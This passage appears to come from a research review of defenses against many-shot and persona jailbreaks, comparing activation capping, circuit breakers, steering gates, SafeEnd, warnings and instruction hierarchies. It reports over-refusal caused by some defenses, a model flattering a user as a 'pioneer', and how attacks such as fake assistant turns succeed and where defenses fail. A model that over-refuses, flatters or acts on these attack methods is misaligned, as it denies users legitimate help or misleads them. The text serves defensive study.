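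Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a single direction that separates a model's usual character from all others. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as lawyer and ghost, while answering 240 questions. They computed the axis by subtracting the average activation across roles from the average for the default assistant.

They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Drift made harmful answers more likely but not certain. For example, the roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing a demon gave more harmful answers to later questions.

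To prevent drift, the researchers capped the projection in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded answers from both the default assistant and the roles. In one replayed conversation, a user was becoming convinced that they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen had originally called the user a pioneer, but with the cap it responded cautiously.

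Lu and colleagues also tested the cap on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a harmful character. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. That reduction is relative to the rate before capping, when these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work. Without a jailbreak, the same questions produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

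The preserved abilities are encouraging for selective suppression, but none of the four tests measures how much a model gains from examples in its prompt. The cap also acts more often in ordinary use than the two-number example suggests. Its threshold is close to the default assistant's average, so it probably adjusts many normal answers slightly. Requests for a particular authorial voice also moved the models away from the assistant, so a cap might make them worse at fiction.

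Many-shot jailbreaks may work differently from the jailbreaks in this study, which instruct the model to play a character. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. A many-shot prompt relies on the text before the final question, so part of its effect may lie outside this axis, and the cap would not block that part.

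### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, build a similar protection into the weights, so they need no intervention while the model runs. Training makes harmful content produce activations perpendicular to the ones it used to produce. If later layers relied on the old direction to continue a harmful answer, they no longer receive that signal.

*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) tested this method and others against a jailbreak that puts a harmful request in the past tense. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from OR-Bench that the models refused.

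| Model | Attacks, before | Attacks, after | Needless refusals, before | Needless refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42 | 0 | 28.9 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51 | 47 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 | 36 | 70.5 | 71.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 | 20 | 43.5 | 43.1 |

Circuit breakers stopped the attack completely on Llama, but the model then refused most of the harmless requests. They changed little on the other three models. General knowledge scores stayed the same on all four. Other settings for each model might have worked better, and the comparison covers only one kind of attack.

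Park and colleagues' own method had a similar side effect. It learns scaling factors for the outputs of a few attention heads that the attack depends on, applies them while fine-tuning the model, and then removes them. This reduced the attack success rate on Llama to 8%, but the rate of needless refusals rose to 66.8%.

### Steering against many-shot jailbreaks

Ackerman and Panickssery almost eliminated many-shot jailbreaks in a small Llama model by fine-tuning it, but they had first hoped to do this by steering. They reasoned that a model copies a fake assistant's replies because it treats them as its own, so steering it to treat them as written by a user might stop the copying.

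The researchers tried three vectors. One came from their earlier research on how a model recognizes its own writing. Another contrasted the model's activations on the real user and assistant markers, and the third contrasted its activations on the text inside those markers. They added the vectors at various layers and strengths. In some trials, they first removed the activations' existing component along these vectors and then set that component to a fixed level, which comes close to holding a direction in place. Every version was either too weak to stop the jailbreaks or also disrupted normal in-context processing.

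The researchers suspected that the model treated the unfamiliar vectors as noise, so they also added the vectors during fine-tuning. They also tried random vectors and vectors learned during training. None of these methods reliably beat fine-tuning alone. In one experiment, they marked some random tokens with a "user" vector and others with an "assistant" vector, and trained the model to repeat only the tokens marked "assistant". It learned to do this perfectly, but this did not help it resist jailbreaks.

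These failures are stronger evidence against steering with vectors that represent who is speaking than against steering in general. All the meaningful vectors were of this kind, and a model needs that information to follow any conversation, so disturbing it would naturally damage useful learning. Ackerman and Panickssery did not try the refusal direction or an axis for the assistant's character, and they applied the vectors regardless of what the user was asking.

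*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It proves that, under practical assumptions, steering almost certainly puts a model in an internal state that no prompt could produce. An exact match would be very unlikely anyway, because a context window allows only finitely many prompts while activations vary continuously, and the theorem does not rule out close matches.

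The researchers tried to reproduce steered activations in three open models using prompts full of examples, but the resulting activations remained far from the steered ones. Steering and many-shot prompts may therefore change behavior through different mechanisms. Erasing a direction disables refusals, but if the mechanisms differ, bad examples may weaken refusals without acting on that direction, and protecting it may not prevent this.

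### A control for following the context

A single direction in a model's activations appears to control whether the model uses the information in its prompt. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), Minder, Du and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", and asked where Paris is. They instructed the models either to use the context or to ignore it. After fine-tuning, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma could usually follow either instruction.

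The researchers then compared the model's activations under the two instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 12 to 16 determined which answer the model would give, so they searched layer 16 for a single direction u that carried the choice. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the projection directly:

h′ = h − (h·u)u + c·u

With c = 6 the model should answer "England", and with c = −6 it should answer "France". A question counted as correct only if the model got both versions right. The fine-tuned model scored 83% when steered by c, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked in a version of Llama without this fine-tuning, which scored 73%, far better than it did with the instruction. Gemma and Mistral have similar directions.

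Setting c to −6 permanently would be a crude defense, because the model would ignore documents, corrections and new facts along with misinformation. Minder and colleagues studied factual questions and arithmetic rather than harmful requests, and the control worked best when the model could copy its answer from the context.

One result suggests that the steering controls only part of in-context learning. The base version of Llama scored 0% without examples because it had not been trained to follow instructions. With ten examples of the task in its prompt, it did very well under the same steering. To get both versions of a question right, it had to ignore the false statement when c was −6 while still using the examples to work out what to do. So a model can apparently reject a claim in its context and still learn a task from that context. Following the context's claims and learning a task from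 its examples are both in-context learning in the broad sense, and separating them is a small step toward selective suppression.

However, a many-shot jailbreak teaches a way of behaving, so it may be more like the ten examples than the false statement. Minder and colleagues leave open whether a model could learn to adjust the control by itself to suit the situation. Selective suppression would need this adjustment for each request.

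### Steering only when the request calls for it

Steering along any refusal direction tends to make a model refuse everything, so most of the selectivity has to come from choosing when to steer. Conditional activation steering (CAST) controls this with a second direction, called a condition vector. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), CAST compares the activations with this vector while the model processes the prompt, and adds the refusal vector only if the similarity crosses a threshold. Developers choose the threshold that best separates a set of harmful prompts from a set of harmless ones.

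Such a gate can fail badly on prompts unlike those in either set. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTSTEER* that CAST's gate often opened for ordinary math questions. Accuracy on the school math test GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 0.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 82.9% to 1.1% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Kwon and colleagues' own gate averages the similarity between the activations and the refusal direction across all layers, and steers the model only if the average is positive. With this gate, math accuracy in both models stayed within half a percentage point of the original. In Llama, 95.9% of the requests that triggered steering were harmful, but only 76.5% of harmful requests triggered it. Kwon and colleagues accepted these misses to avoid interfering with harmless requests, which are far more common in normal use.

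Other gates restrict steering to part of the activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) gates each number in the activation separately. It leaves a number unchanged if it carries little information about the unwanted behavior, or if its value is already more typical of good behavior than of bad. Like a cap, this avoids pushing the model further than necessary. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, Gemma-3 4B produced toxic continuations 6.52% of the time. An existing gate that controls only when steering happens reduced this to 3.52%, and adding GAPS to that gate reduced it to 0.48% for the same permitted loss of general ability.

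The researchers also steered models away from single subjects, such as football or clouds. With CAST and the extra gates, the chosen subject still came up in Gemma's text about half as often as before. Steering can target particular content, but far too unreliably to protect a behavior.

*AlphaSteer* replaces the open-or-shut gate with a matrix. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compute the new activation as

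h′ = h + λΔh

They choose the matrix Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. This is the null-space method that Niu and colleagues used to protect weights, applied to activations. Like that method, it can work against many-shot jailbreaks only if harmful examples produce distinctive activations. The activation drift that Chen and colleagues plotted suggests that they might.

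A developer can also use a gate to limit steering to one chosen behavior. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) first uses a classifier to decide whether a request concerns shutting the model down. If so, the method tries up to five steering strengths and picks the weakest one that changes the response enough. It leaves all other requests unsteered. In principle, a developer could control each protected behavior separately with its own gate, even if all the gates used the same refusal direction.

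A gate could fail because the context can change the activations it reads. Kwon and colleagues' gate opens when a model is already inclined to refuse. Bad examples may reduce that inclination, so the gate could close when the model needs steering. A gate that looks for harm instead of refusal might resist bad examples better, since jailbroken models can still recognize harm. But when Kwon and colleagues tested a gate that compares prompts with typical harmful and harmless ones, it missed many harmful requests.

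Developers could run the gate on the final request alone, so that bad examples and other earlier text could not close it. But the gate would then miss disguised requests whose meaning depends on that text.

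## Changing the prompt or limiting who can teach the model

Developers can also change what a model learns from its prompt without directly altering its ability to learn. They can add refusals or warnings to the prompt, or teach the model to trust some parts of it more than others. Adding text to the prompt is easy, and two such additions cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking to a few percent. But researchers have hardly measured how much these defenses reduce useful learning.

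### Refusals and warnings

Adding examples of refusals to the prompt might counteract examples that teach a model to misbehave. Anil and colleagues tested this by recording Claude 2.0's refusals of 20 harmful questions and placing these exchanges before each attack. Against attacks with 205 bad examples, the refusals lowered the attack's success rate on questions about deception only from 61% to 54%. More refusals might work better, but they consider it impractical to lengthen the defense whenever an attacker lengthens the attack.

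They then tried a written warning before the attack and a short reminder after the final question. In the warning, they told the model that the question might be a trick or harmless, and that it was free to refuse. This lowered the attack's success rate to 2%, about the lowest their judge could measure, given its own error rate of about 2%.

The warning may have worked better than the refusals because it changes what the dialogue appears to be. Twenty refusals followed by 205 harmful answers look like an assistant that gave up refusing, so a model that continues the pattern will comply. With a warning, the dialogue looks more like a transcript of someone else misbehaving, which the real assistant is more likely to follow with a refusal. Position may also matter, since the refusals come first in the prompt and the reminder comes last. Anil and colleagues did not test the warning and the reminder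 separately, nor did they test either defense on useful tasks, where a prompt that always encourages refusal could easily increase over-refusal.

### How examples add up

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found that even ordinary helpful exchanges can protect some models. They put harmless questions with helpful answers in front of harmful questions with harmful answers, then asked one of 1,404 new harmful questions. They fitted the probability p that the model would comply with

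log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · log(N_h + 1) + β₂ · log(N_b + 1)

N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. If β₂ is negative, harmless examples make compliance less likely. β₂ was −0.20 for Gemma-4-31B and −0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so adding 31 harmless examples multiplies the odds of compliance by 32 to the power β₂, or about one half, for both models. Harmless examples had no clear effect in OLMo-3.1-32B and made compliance slightly more likely in gpt-oss-20B.

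Dai and Patel suggest that harmless exchanges reinforce a model's usual character as a helpful and harmless assistant. But an earlier version of OLMo, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, complied more often after harmless examples, and preference training removed the effect. The researchers also found a strong recency bias, meaning that the latest examples have the most influence. A defense should therefore work best near the end of the prompt.

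### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues propose a defense called SafeEnd in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. SafeEnd adds a single exchange after the user's request. In it, a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. The text is the same for every model and request.

The table shows the percentage of many-shot attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

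| Model | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

Placing ten refusals in the prompt lowered the attack success rate for Llama on HarmBench only to 55.0%, much as Anil and colleagues found with Claude 2.0. SafeEnd also remained effective as attacks grew from 32 to 256 examples. Attacks succeeded at most about 4% of the time in the four models tested at these lengths. But the examples must have been short, because the average prompt for GPT-4o had only 2,649 tokens, while Anil and colleagues used attacks of up to about 70,000 tokens.

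Chen and colleagues' figures for Qwen before the defense are somewhat inconsistent. The rate with 32 examples is 39.5% in their main results but 22.0% in their test of longer attacks, where it reaches 39.5% only with 256 examples. This affects the size of the improvement more than its direction.

SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of two kinds of multi-turn attack to exactly 0% in all four models. One of these attacks had succeeded against GPT-4o every time on AdvBench. Such a perfect result needs checking by hand, because the appended exchange comes after the real request. A model might respond to the exchange instead, and Llama Guard 3 would rate that answer as safe. The researchers also call for human evaluation and for tests against attackers who adapt to the defense.

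Models evidently still answered the right question when requests were harmless. Llama's score on the math test GSM8K fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and none of the four models lost more than 0.7 points on any of five general and two long-context benchmarks. Llama refused 9.2% of harmless requests from XSTest, up from 9.0%. Qwen's refusal rate on another harmless set, OKTest, doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

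None of these tests compares a model's scores with and without examples, so they cannot show whether SafeEnd weakens useful in-context learning. It might, because *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that even a correct example can make answers worse if its input does not resemble the user's question. A refusal about computer security has little in common with a translation exercise, and SafeEnd puts it where recent examples have the most influence. Researchers could check by measuring learning curves with the user's examples in different positions, such as the start and end of the system message and of the user's message, the four positions that *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) compares.

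### Why one example might outweigh many

Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd with the same theory they use for activation drift, in which each example acts like a small step of fine-tuning. If x is the harmful request, its activation shifts by

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

They argue that one refusal can cancel many harmful examples because safety training has taught the model to treat different harmful requests nearly the same way. A refusal therefore produces a large, concentrated gradient, while the gradients of harmful examples are weaker and more scattered.

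This explanation has two problems. Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so an exchange that comes after the request cannot change the request's activations. It can only affect later ones, such as those at the start of the answer. The formula also adds up the shifts without regard to order, but order mattered. With the same refusal, Llama's success rate on HarmBench was 58.0% when the refusal came at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when it came in the middle.

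The claim about gradients is also doubtful. A model usually learns little from an answer if it already assigns that answer a high probability, and a safety-trained model assigns a very high probability to refusing harmful requests. Many bad examples might make a refusal unlikely again, but Chen and colleagues report no measurements of the gradients.

Recency bias is a simpler explanation. It predicts that a refusal placed just before the real request would also work well, but the refusal would have to come last if the model is only continuing the refusal it has just read. The researchers did not test a refusal just before the request. They also did not try ending the prompt with a harmless question and a helpful answer, which would show whether the refusal itself matters or any late interruption would work.

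### Who is speaking

A developer can make the model's response depend on who wrote each part of the prompt, instead of adding text. Chat models receive each message marked with its role, such as system, user, assistant or tool. According to Ackerman and Panickssery, training teaches a model that system messages are authoritative, assistant messages are usually its own well-behaved answers, and user and tool messages may contain anything.

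The standard many-shot attack uses fake assistant messages. Anil and colleagues note that this requires the API, where developers can submit whole dialogues, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert made-up turns.

Input sanitization, which deletes role markers that users type, protected the small Llama model much less against insults than against harmful questions, and it did not flatten the slope for insults at all. After four insulting examples, the original model gave answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate 58% of the time with genuine markers and 49% of the time with labels the attacker had to invent. On Claude 2.0, changing the labels seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had not covered the new format.

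Describing the examples may help more than removing their labels. Liu and colleagues showed Gemini the same reckless financial advice as question-and-answer pairs. The advice did not affect its answers to unrelated questions when they described the pairs as negative examples or as other people's cases. When they presented the pairs as a log of an assistant's replies, 3.9% of answers were misaligned, and an instruction to continue in the same style raised this to 52.3%. In another test, they added a system message marking such material as untrusted evidence, and human raters found no misaligned answers among those they sampled. The researchers did not test the message against attackers who adapt to it.

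### Training a model to rank its sources

An instruction hierarchy gives each role a priority, usually system first, then the developer of the product, then the user, and finally tools such as web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it by starting with B₀, the set of all possible answers, and going through the roles in order. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that role i allows, then

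Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, unless that would leave no answers, in which case Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose a system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for the PIN in French, the model ignores the request because it conflicts with the system message. The model still answers a request for a recipe in French, since it can do so without revealing the PIN.

This rule would come close to selective suppression if the model applied it to examples. The model would learn from a user's vocabulary pairs, which conflict with no system rule, but ignore a pattern of harmful answers that a system rule forbids. But the model must recognize that a series of examples implies an instruction about how to answer, and then apply the hierarchy to that instruction.

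Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks such as keeping a password secret or replying only in a given format. A second model without safeguards wrote messages to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and a short program checked whether it had. The training made GPT-5-Mini much more robust but somewhat worse at ordinary conversation.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
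|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe behavior in general safety tests | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

Scores on science and math questions stayed about the same. To keep the model from refusing acceptable requests, the researchers included requests in the training data that only looked forbidden. When they left these out, helpfulness on the safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

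They also tested repeating the higher-priority instruction after the user's text, which resembles the reminder that Anil and colleagues used. Repetition made the original model more robust but slightly less capable. The trained model gained little robustness from such additions and lost more ability, so warnings in the prompt may become less worthwhile as training improves. The trained model was still vulnerable. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against it, the attacks succeeded more and more often.

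Other models follow the hierarchy much less reliably. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-8B was trained on conflicts between system and user messages, but it still handled only 38.66% of tool-use tasks correctly when the sources conflicted, compared with 84.20% when they agreed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) argues that a model can internally give a user's request too much weight despite such training.

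*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tests a defense that presents suspicious text as the output of a tool, which is supposed to have the least authority, and finds that models sometimes trust the text more as a result. The paper suggests this happens because tools usually return correct information in training, so models learn to trust their output.

### When the source is the wrong guide

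All this research mainly concerns conflicting instructions, which a many-shot attack need not contain. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on context. The same email may be plain information or an implied request to share confidential details. Similarly, a classifier can treat a list of examples as material to label, while a chatbot treats it as a guide to how to behave. Guo and colleagues did not measure whether their training flattens the learning curve for harmful examples or preserves it for useful ones.

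Trust in a source also does not determine what a model should learn from it. Moderators need to show a model abusive comments, and a novelist may supply a villain's dialogue for it to continue. But a web page from an unknown author may contain the only worked examples for a new programming library. A model that did not learn from tool output would be safer but unable to use the library.

Many-shot jailbreaking is especially hard to handle this way because the attacker is usually the user, the same person whose examples the model is supposed to learn from. A user who supplies jailbreak examples has the same role marker as one who supplies translation examples. The developer therefore still has to specify which behaviors are off limits in a higher-priority message.

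More levels of trust would help with some of these cases. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that current methods tie trust to a few role labels fixed during training, but an AI agent may need to distinguish many sources within one role. For example, an employer's internal manual and a stranger's web page may both arrive as tool output. With more levels, the agent could learn working methods from the manual and take only facts from the web page.

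### Limiting how much a context can hurt

Wynn and colleagues limit the average harm the context does, compared with the answer the model would have given without it. They do not try to judge the context's source or content. Their method builds on Halawi and colleagues' finding that wrong examples do most of their damage in a model's later layers.

After each layer in the second half of the network, the method reads off a provisional answer and its probability. If the probability reaches a threshold λ, the model gives that answer and skips the remaining layers. If no layer reaches the threshold, the model discards the context and answers without it. The cost of using the context c for question x is

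ℓ_c = error(answer to x with c) − error(answer to x without c)

This is positive when the context makes the answer worse and negative when it helps. The researchers use a calibration set of questions, correct answers and contexts to choose λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold then satisfies

average of ℓ_c on new cases ≤ ε

Developers choose ε and δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, they can be 90% confident that using contexts will raise the error rate by at most five percentage points on average.

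The guarantee assumes that new cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration set. It also covers only the average across all contexts, helpful and harmful. Suppose that half of all contexts lower the error rate by 20 points and the other half raise it by 25. The average increase is 2.5 points, which satisfies a limit of five even though the harmful contexts far exceed it. Counting every improvement as zero gives an average of 12.5 points and correctly rejects this threshold. Even then, rare harmful contexts can do serious damage without raising the average much.

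Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no guarantee for harmful contexts alone or for worst-case prompts, so it cannot meet the first condition of selective suppression.

They tested the method on eight classification tasks, where half of the contexts contained wrong labels, and on questions about short passages. The average harm stayed within the chosen limit throughout. On the passage questions, the model discarded misleading passages 3.0% of the time and useful ones 0.9% of the time. When it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without context was better 71% of the time.

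The method would need changes for longer answers because, as the researchers note, a model might be confident about only one or two tokens of a long harmful reply. Discarding the context would also be a poor fallback in conversation, where a request such as "make it shorter" can't be understood without the earlier text.

### What each defense costs

| Defense | Access needed | Main cost | Effect on useful learning |
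|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals at the start | Control of the prompt | 0.3 seconds for ten examples | Not measured |
| Warning and reminder | Control of the prompt | A few sentences per request | Not measured |
| SafeEnd | Control of the prompt | 0.05 seconds per request | Benchmarks fall by at most 0.7 points, but gains from examples not measured |
| Deleting false role markers | Control of the prompt | Very little | Not measured separately |
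| Instruction hierarchy | Ability to train the model | Reinforcement learning against an attacker model | Slightly worse chat answers, but gains from examples not measured |
| Early exit with a risk limit | The model's internal layers and labeled calibration data | Calibration for each use, though the model runs fewer layers | Measured, and small on some tasks |

The times come from Chen and colleagues' tests of Llama with 64-example attacks. Only Wynn and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of useful examples their defense preserves. On some tasks, they found thresholds that kept at least 95% of the accuracy gained from correct examples and gave higher accuracy than the full model when the examples were wrong. On other tasks, better protection against wrong examples meant losing more of the benefit of correct ones.

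A company that serves a model through its own website can add a warning or SafeEnd immediately and measure the learning curves before and after. These defenses offer no protection once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model controls its prompt and can leave out the extra text. A trained hierarchy stays in the weights, but whoever runs the model can put their own examples in the system message, where they get the highest rank.
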